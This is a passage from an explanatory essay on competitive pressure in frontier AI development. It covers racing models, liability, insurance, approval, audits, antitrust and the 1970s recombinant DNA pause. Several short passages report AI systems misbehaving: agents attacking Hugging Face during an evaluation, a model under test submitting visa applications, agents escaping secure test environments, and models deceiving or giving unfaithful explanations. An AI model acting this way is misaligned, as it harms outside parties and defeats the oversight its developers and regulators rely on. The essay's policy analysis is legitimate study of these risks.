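In the middle range, a common rule would only have to convince each firm that the other will slow down, because slowing down would then be in its own interest. But pacing requires more of the leader than an equal slowdown would. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, the leader slows down and lets the other firm catch up before they continue together. Karpf objected that Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic keep its lead.

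Firms well beyond the threshold may not be willing to wait for safety research to catch up. In the example with a 3% hazard rate, two firms level with each other would pause for up to about 2.6 years. If safety research took longer, they would rather keep racing and accept the risk. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the limits of 2% and 4% would fall to 0.8% and 1.6%, so a 3% hazard rate would exceed both and rule out permanent racing.

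The firms in this model know where the threshold is and how dangerous it is to cross it. Real developers do not understand their models well enough to know either. If one company believes the hazard rate is 1% and another believes it is 5%, the first may race even though both are acting sensibly on their beliefs. On the other hand, the firms in the model care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also cared about harm to others.

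In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for two countries deciding whether to pause work on AI far more capable than people. Both race if they think losing control would do little harm compared with the reward for winning, and both pause if they think the harm would be much greater. In between, each may be willing to pause but fear that the other will not. Sometimes the leading country pauses while the other races because it sees a chance to overtake. A smaller reward for winning makes a joint pause easier to sustain.

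### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

Fudenberg and Koh also add a delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the other firm cannot see the capability. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then starts racing too.

How much this matters depends on how much the firms gain from pacing. In the example with a 3% hazard rate, pacing would survive a delay of up to about eight years. At 2.1%, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, a delay of more than about eight months would undermine it. These periods would be shorter in a faster-moving industry. If every yearly rate were ten times higher, eight years would become about ten months.

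Knowing about rivals helps firms restrain each other in Fudenberg and Koh's model, while it increased the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other's actions. Learning that a rival has nearly caught up may tempt a firm to cut corners, but if it learns that a rival has broken an agreement, it can retaliate, and the threat of retaliation can keep both firms to the agreement. Publishing progress is therefore more likely to help if companies have already agreed on a pace.

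How soon firms learn that a rival has stopped also matters. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, studied firms that cannot restart development once they stop. Even when these firms see each other's decisions immediately, they take development at least as far as a firm without competitors would. If they learn only later that a rival has stopped, they may take it even further.

### How much a common rule could achieve

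Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantified the difference between racing and a common rule. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A larger share shortens the period but leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe. A catastrophe caused by any one company ruins all three.

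The companies go faster than they would if they decided together, for two reasons. First, they compete for a commercial prize that an early company is more likely to win. Second, each company ignores what the others would lose in a catastrophe (an externality), so it counts only a third of the hazard its own research adds.

Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the hazard before a company will accept it. With N companies, the answer is

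Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the industry is worth. With three companies, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule it is just r, or 0.25%, because a delay that applies to everyone leaves each company's odds unchanged.

| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
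|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 30 months | 47% |
| No reward for arriving first | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the extra risk attributed to the contest depends on which of the two causes Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction a common rule achieves. If Gan instead first makes each company count all the hazard it adds, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The two causes reinforce each other because a company that ignores most of the risk is also more willing to gamble for the prize.

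In Gan's model, one company's restraint helps much less than a common rule. If one company adopts the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals reduce their research from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about 27% as large as the one from applying the same limit to everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a credible commitment to go slower should make rivals slow down. In Gan's model rivals do slow down, but not nearly enough. A voluntary promise by all three would not hold, since each would gain by speeding up again.

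Spending more on safety also helps less than one might expect. If every company raises the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%, because the companies use some of the extra safety to race faster. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%. Gan therefore expects the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, to leave the race unchanged.

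In the model, publishing every research finding immediately would slow companies to the same pace as a common rule would, since no company could get ahead. Gan doubts that real open-source releases would work this well, because companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

These numbers depend heavily on assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing companies would use half their computing power for research. Gan then set the strength of the contest to whatever value would make them choose that share, so the model is not independent evidence that the contest is strong.

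Gan also repeated the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe. The common rule still reduced the chance to 4%, but the contest's share of that reduction, averaged over the two orders of removal, fell from 65% to 44%. With a chance below about 12%, no contest could make companies race as fast as Gan had assumed. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates are 5–10%, although those estimates do not assume a race at full speed.

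The common rule in the table would be best for the companies, but not necessarily for society. It leaves out what customers would lose by waiting four more years for better AI, which favors a shorter wait, and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the industry, which favors a longer one.

### An experiment with an artificial race

People may not behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people in pairs and asked them to choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The choice resembles the one in the earlier model from *To regulate or not* (2019), where unsafe developers move faster but risk losing their gains.

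In each round, a safe choice moved a participant forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also brought a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Each unsafe choice added to the participant's risk of a setback, which could happen only if that person won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Someone in the 60% group who chose unsafe development half the time would have a 30% risk.

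Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the hypotheses that people would choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was higher, and that a person's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. Unsafe choices were about as common in the 90% group as in the 60% group.

They then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. In the most detailed analyses, a rival's unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds. People who made an unsafe choice in the first round also tended to make more of them later.

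The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, the one further behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development. This difference was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis, and the estimates suggest that it disappeared or reversed for players who had just chosen unsafe development. The researchers found these patterns after their original hypotheses had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

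The experiment also cannot show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival and there was no group without competition for comparison. Hill and Stein's survey of structural biologists did make that comparison, but only with imaginary projects. An unsafe choice in the experiment endangered only the person who made it, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt rivals and the public. Still, if people copy each other's unsafe choices, a few hasty companies could make a whole industry less careful, and early restraint might spread too.

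### When safety increases a provider's profits

Competition can also encourage safety when a product's faults hurt the people who pay for it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a company that provides a language model to several competing businesses. For example, travel agencies might use it in a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

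The provider can pay for further safety training, which helps all the agencies, and each agency can also train its own version. Tsoy assumes that accidents neither make the provider liable nor damage its reputation. The provider still has a reason to invest, because a safer model saves the agencies money, which lets the provider negotiate a higher fee.

But the provider may invest too little, because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose $8 million of safety training would save the agencies $10 million, and the provider could recover half of that saving through higher fees. The training would be worthwhile for the industry as a whole, but the provider would lose $3 million by paying for it.

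Competition between the agencies has the opposite effect. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others, so the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. In Gan's model, competing for the prize makes companies less careful because speed wins it, whereas these agencies win customers partly by reducing accidents.

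Tsoy's model covers ordinary mistakes that more training data can reduce, such as offensive answers or bad advice. It does not cover catastrophes or harm to people unconnected with the agencies. In the model, a minimum safety standard increases investment, but a strict one also reduces profits, which could slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market.

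## Ways to make firms learn before they deploy

Tsoy's minimum safety standard is one way to make companies learn more before they sell a product. Lawmakers, economists and companies have suggested others, including liability, compulsory insurance, approval before release, audits, public money for research, and agreements to slow down. Each is meant to change one of the four steps in the argument about competition.

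Many experts think practical safety measures would reduce the risk from competition between AI developers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on how likely various AI risks were to cause a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion of damage. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competition between developers at about 17% if governments and companies carried on as before, and at between 5% and 10% with practical safety measures in place. These are averages of opinions, and nobody can check them against past catastrophes.

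### Liability

Liability law makes a company pay for harm it causes, which addresses the third step of the argument, that other people bear part of the harm. The same experts judged AI developers and governments most responsible for dealing with the risks, but users and the public most exposed to them. A developer that expected to pay for every injury would have a reason to look for faults before release, even when racing its competitors.

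But a company cannot pay more than it owns. Steven Shavell, a legal scholar at Harvard, analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Let x be the cost of taking care, p(x) the chance of an accident, L the harm an accident would do and A the firm's assets. Society is best off when the firm minimizes

x + p(x)L.

If the firm is liable for all the harm it causes but owns less than L, it will instead minimize

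x + p(x)A.

Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of harm and the firm has $1 billion in assets. A delay costing $20 million would cut the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%. The delay would be worthwhile for society because it would reduce the expected harm by $50 million. But it would reduce the firm's own expected loss by only $5 million, so the firm does not wait.

The firm may also sell a product that nobody should sell. If it expects to earn $60 million from the product, it will accept an average loss of $10 million, even though the product would cost society an average of $100 million without the delay and $70 million with it.

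Shavell showed that the problem is smaller when courts hold a firm liable only for negligence, because a firm that takes reasonable care then owes nothing. Under strict liability, which applies however careful the firm was, the firm in the example would wait only if it had at least $4 billion. Under a negligence rule that treated waiting as reasonable care, $2 billion would be enough. But to apply that rule, a court must know what care was reasonable, which is hard to judge when nobody understands the technology well.

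The leading AI developers are much richer than the firm in the example. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its share sale alone, so it would have to take a $10 billion claim seriously. The problem remains for start-ups, and for any catastrophe costing trillions of dollars. The example also leaves out what a firm trying to stay ahead of its rivals might lose by delaying.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed making developers strictly liable for harm that arises from the special dangers of advanced AI, and requiring them to carry insurance. He would also let courts award punitive damages after a smaller accident that could easily have become a catastrophe. The company would then pay for the larger risk in advance, since an actual catastrophe could bankrupt it or leave no functioning court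 to hear the case.

For example, suppose a fault has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $10 million, and a 1% chance of causing a minor accident. If courts added $1 billion in punitive damages after the minor accident, the developer's expected penalty would equal the $10 million catastrophic risk it had imposed on everyone else.

Courts would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened, and two experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a thousand. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Weil recognizes that legislatures might have to change these rules. But his case for accepting rough estimates is fairly strong, because a court that ignores the catastrophic risk in effect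 treats it as zero.

In late 2026 American developers mostly faced the ordinary law on negligence and defective products. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide. The European Union abandoned a planned directive on AI liability that year. Its member states had until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised product liability directive, which covers software. That directive compensates only individuals, so it would not help a company whose systems an AI agent had attacked.

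### Compulsory insurance

Insurance also addresses the third step, by making a firm pay for a risk before anything goes wrong. A firm like the one in the example has little reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium for $10 billion of cover would go toward claims that the firm could never have paid itself. The law would therefore have to require the cover.

The table shows the firm's average costs in the example, in millions of dollars, assuming the insurer charges exactly the average loss it expects.

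| | Release now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to society | 100 | 70 |
| Cost to a strictly liable firm without insurance | 10 | 25 |
| Cost to an insured firm, if the insurer can see whether it waits | 100 | 70 |
| Cost to an insured firm, if the insurer cannot see | 100 | 120 |

In the third row, the firm waits because it saves $50 million on its premium. In the last row, the insurer assumes the worst and charges $100 million whether or not the firm waits, so the firm would spend $20 million on waiting and save nothing. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) reached the same conclusion more generally, finding that compulsory insurance improves the incentive to take care if insurers can observe that care and weakens it if they cannot. Compulsory insurance may also keep out firms that have little money but whose products would have been worth having.

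Unlike Hartford's inspectors, who could look inside a boiler, an insurer may not know whether an AI developer's safety test would have revealed a dangerous model, even though it can check whether the test was run. Insurance could therefore encourage developers to use existing tests without giving them much reason to invent better ones.

Insurers can price a risk that has no record of past losses if they limit how much they will pay. They estimate the risk by working through imagined accidents, borrowing figures from similar risks and testing the product. Suppose an insurer thinks the yearly chance of an accident is somewhere between 0.1% and 2%. A fair premium for $25 million of cover is then between $25,000 and $500,000, and the insurer can survive a mistake. For $10 billion of cover, the premium is between $10 million and $200 million, and one accident could bankrupt the insurer. Private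 insurers limited their cover in a similar way in the 1950s, when they offered up to $60 million per nuclear reactor.

AI is also difficult to insure because thousands of businesses may use the same model. A single fault in a popular model could lead to thousands of claims in a week, whereas house fires mostly happen one at a time.

The AI insurance policies on sale mainly cover limited, ordinary losses. Munich Re, a large German insurer, has covered AI that performs worse than its seller promised since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London introduced a policy for losses from faulty AI tools such as chatbots. Another start-up, AIUC, insures AI agents that meet its own standard. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new service that combines an established security audit with certification under that standard and repeats the technical tests every three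 months.

Other insurers have been withdrawing. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Businesses whose insurers adopt the exclusions may have to buy separate cover, which could lead them to ask how reliable a model is. But developers had little cover compared with the harm they might do. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to about $300 million of cover for AI risks, and that some people familiar with the policy thought the amount was much lower.

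### Approval before release

Pre-market approval changes the first step, in which firms benefit from being early. A developer could not profit from being first until a regulator had accepted its evidence, though developers would still race to be first, as drug companies do.

AI regulators could not simply copy drug trials, since AI has no standard dose or patient. Many people propose safety cases instead, in which a company has to persuade the regulator that the remaining risk is acceptable, rather than follow a fixed list of precautions. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on one of them, Piper Alpha, killed 167 people in 1988.

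Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen, in *Safety Cases* (2024), described four arguments that an AI developer could make:

- *Inability.* The model is not capable of causing a disaster.
- *Control.* The model might be capable of it, but safeguards would stop it.
- *Trustworthiness.* The model could cause a disaster but would not do so.
- *Deference.* A trustworthy AI adviser judges the model to be safe.

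A developer can support the first argument with behavioural tests, but that argument fails as models become more capable. The third argument probably requires some understanding of how the model works internally, because behavioural tests can miss deception. A regulator that refused to rely on behavioural tests alone would give developers a strong commercial reason to invest in interpretability.

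In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a new technology that raises productivity but may turn out to be harmful. Society learns more about the danger over time, but some businesses that adopt the technology cannot switch back. The best policy in the model is usually to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

A simplified example shows why time helps. Suppose a technology has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous one causes a disaster at a hazard rate of 20% a year. The chance that the technology is dangerous falls to 27% after five years without a disaster, and to 12% after ten. A business that cannot reverse its decision may do well to wait for that information.

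Acemoglu and Lensman found that a more promising technology can deserve slower adoption. If the possible harm grows along with productivity, rapid improvement increases that harm and makes it more valuable to learn about the technology before adopting it. Businesses adopt too quickly because they ignore part of the harm to others. A single tax on all uses helps but is generally not enough, because some sectors are much riskier than others. Regulators might, for example, let an AI model help write advertisements but keep it out of power stations.

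Requiring approval could protect established companies from competition. A safety case costing $50 million would take 0.5% of the revenue of a developer that earns $10 billion, but all the revenue of one that earns $50 million. The AI Central blog post *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the largest developers support safety rules partly for this reason. Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring approval only for the most capable models, whose developers already spend billions. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a race with fewer competitors is also safer, although customers might pay higher prices as a result.

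Timing is a harder problem. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. Regulators would also have to approve some training and internal use, and do so quickly, because developers replace their best models every few months. But a regulator with a deadline may rush its decisions, as the FDA has.

In late 2026 the United States had no general approval rule for AI models. In June President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't need permission to release them. China comes closer to an approval system. Since 2023 it has required many public chatbots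 to pass a security assessment and register, though much of the assessment concerns political content.

### Audits and disclosure

An audit gives customers, insurers and courts information they need to penalize a careless company, and so supports the other remedies for the third step, but it does not stop the company from releasing a product. A disclosure rule that applies to every developer also removes the disadvantage that Facebook would have faced if it had been the only company to publish its research.

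On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its main terms. Each company agreed to:

1. Monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. It must also ensure that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
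2. Give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. Have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and oversee the repairs.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord suggests that turning these steps into law may make sense as the technology develops, but it is voluntary. AI Central points out that it set no deadlines or penalties and asked for less than several signatories had publicly demanded. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that it specified neither a common auditor nor a single testing method.

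The government has since filled some of the gaps. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the task force met the companies on 3 December and announced several dates. By 31 December 2026 each company was to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it would introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 it was to have minimum standards for those controls in place and aim for a first review by its board committee. These dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but such a company still faces no legal penalty.

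*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, has also told developers to report incidents. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that visa applications prompted the task force's first action. A State Department spokesman said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted them. The task force has four months to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

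The accord does not define independence. Desai, who runs an auditing firm, warns that an auditor might have helped design the controls it is checking, or might agree to leave out the largest risks. She wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships and explain what they did not examine. Her firm sells such audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the lenient New York garages show that the concern is real.

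An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that one remedy is to stop firms from choosing and paying their own auditors. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a study of 473 of these factories. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. Checking an audit of an AI model is harder than repeating a smoke measurement, because the second inspector may not know what to look for. The signatories could still pay auditors through a common fund.

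Several states have gone further than the accord by passing laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also requires safety audits. Crowell & Moring reports that California passed further laws in autumn 2026 to create a process for validating AI auditors, which may address part of Desai's objection. Congress was considering a national bill, the FRONTIER Act, that includes risk management and independent evaluation.

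Embedded evaluators would see more than an ordinary auditor. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that Amodei's plan would give an organization such as METR continuing access to a company's systems and training, much like an employee's. An evaluator could then notice a problem while a model was still in training. The companies have offered less access than this. AI Central reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, planned to compel METR, OpenAI and Anthropic to testify. The testimony could reveal how well outside evaluation works, but it might also make companies more reluctant to let evaluators see their mistakes.

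### Paying for understanding directly

Governments and charities can change the second step, in which learning costs a firm time and money, by paying for the learning themselves. The boiler experiments and the publicly funded work on protein structures are earlier examples.

A research grant pays for work before anyone knows whether it will succeed, which suits open questions such as how a neural network reasons. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute announced a fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The same month, the American government's AI Action Plan called for public investment in interpretability. Outside researchers also need access to advanced models, so a grant may achieve little if developers refuse to provide it.

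A prize pays only for success. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea, and the clockmaker John Harrison eventually received most of that sum. The prize has to be large enough to make up for the risk of failure. If a project costs $200 million and has a one-in-four chance of succeeding, a prize of less than $800 million would not cover the cost on average. Several teams may also do the same work while only one gets paid.

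In a purchase commitment, a buyer promises to pay for a product that does not yet exist. Governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion this way for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, which kills many young children in poor countries. Manufacturers received an extra payment for early doses if they agreed to supply later ones cheaply. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, report that the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children. Companies had already nearly finished suitable vaccines, so the commitment mainly helped to get factories built. It is less certain that a similar promise could produce a scientific breakthrough.

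A prize for interpretability would need a test that teams could pass only by making real progress. Judges could secretly train faults into models and ask teams to find them, as Anthropic's researchers have done on a small scale. But a method that finds planted faults might miss those that arise by accident. A government could also promise to buy only models whose developers can explain certain decisions. However, a model can give a convincing explanation that does not describe how it reached its answer, so judges would have to check the explanation against what happened inside the model.

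More safety research can also lead companies to go faster, as it did in Gan's model. Public funding would still be useful, especially for findings that every company can use, but it does not remove the reward for being first.

### Agreements to slow down

The fourth step assumes that each firm decides alone. If competitors agreed to wait, none would fall behind the others. But American competition law exists partly to prevent such agreements, since agreeing to sell less or improve products more slowly usually hurts customers.

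The main antitrust law is the Sherman Act of 1890. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) explains that a developer can pause on its own with little legal risk. But if several developers sign a contract to pause whenever a model fails a safety test, a court might treat the contract as an illegal restriction of output. If companies notify the government of their plans, a 1984 law on joint research limits the damages they may have to pay, but the law firm Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial.

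Six days after Amodei called for pacing, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued their developers. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs argue that the companies' public replies to his essay formed an agreement to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Their evidence of an agreement looks weak, since the companies continued to disagree about the details, but a 1978 Supreme Court decision helps them. A society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public, and the court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous.

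Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies later sought a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging".

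Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a more encouraging response from Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. He referred to a 2014 policy that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats. The policy is a good model for warning rivals about a dangerous fault, but it doesn't settle whether companies may agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release it.

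Congress could avoid most of this uncertainty by passing a law that limits the pace of deployment. Companies are allowed to lobby together for such a law, and they would not break competition rules by obeying it. They would still have influence over the limit, but critics could see the proposal and vote against the legislators who passed it.

Any limit also needs verification, since a company that expects its rivals to cheat has less reason to comply. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Advanced chips would occasionally save a record of what they were computing. Developers would declare how they had trained their models, and inspectors would check those declarations against the chips' records.

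Random chip inspections would work best for large training runs. Suppose inspectors examine one chip in every thousand and no one has falsified the records. A secret run on 10,000 chips would go undetected about once in 22,000 attempts, but a run on 100 chips would go undetected nine times in ten. A company could therefore keep improving its methods through small experiments during an agreed pause. Inspectors would also need to know where the chips were, including those abroad.

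### The recombinant DNA pause of 1974–75

Biologists had no such inspectors when they agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried the altered bacteria might escape and spread, so Berg postponed the experiment.

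In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses into bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to prepare guidelines.

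About 150 people met the following February at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most experiments could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. Riskier work would require better physical barriers and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The participants still advised against a few of the most dangerous experiments. NIH issued its guidelines in 1976.

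As far as anyone knows, no scientist broke the pause. It was short and covered only some experiments, so laboratories had plenty of other work to do. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most depended on public grants, so NIH could easily punish anyone who ignored its rules. The scientists also expected to resume work soon, and no one had a product on sale. Genentech, the first major company to use the technique, was founded in 1976.

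The pause gave biologists time to agree on precautions but taught them little about the danger. They learned more from later experiments in secure laboratories. In one experiment, researchers put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and found that it was far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. NIH relaxed its rules from the late 1970s as such evidence accumulated. Critics can fairly call the original fears exaggerated, but the scientists could not have known that in 1974, and the pause delayed their work by only months.

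A similar pause would be harder for AI companies. They would have to agree on a limit before knowing which experiments are dangerous. Secure testing is also less reliable for AI, since agents have already escaped from secure test environments. Berg wrote in 2008 that the scientists at Asilomar had mostly worked for public institutions, and that agreement would be much harder once companies dominated a field. AI companies would also have to keep paying for their data centres during a pause. NIH could withhold money from a laboratory that ignored the pause, whereas an AI company that did so might attract more investment.
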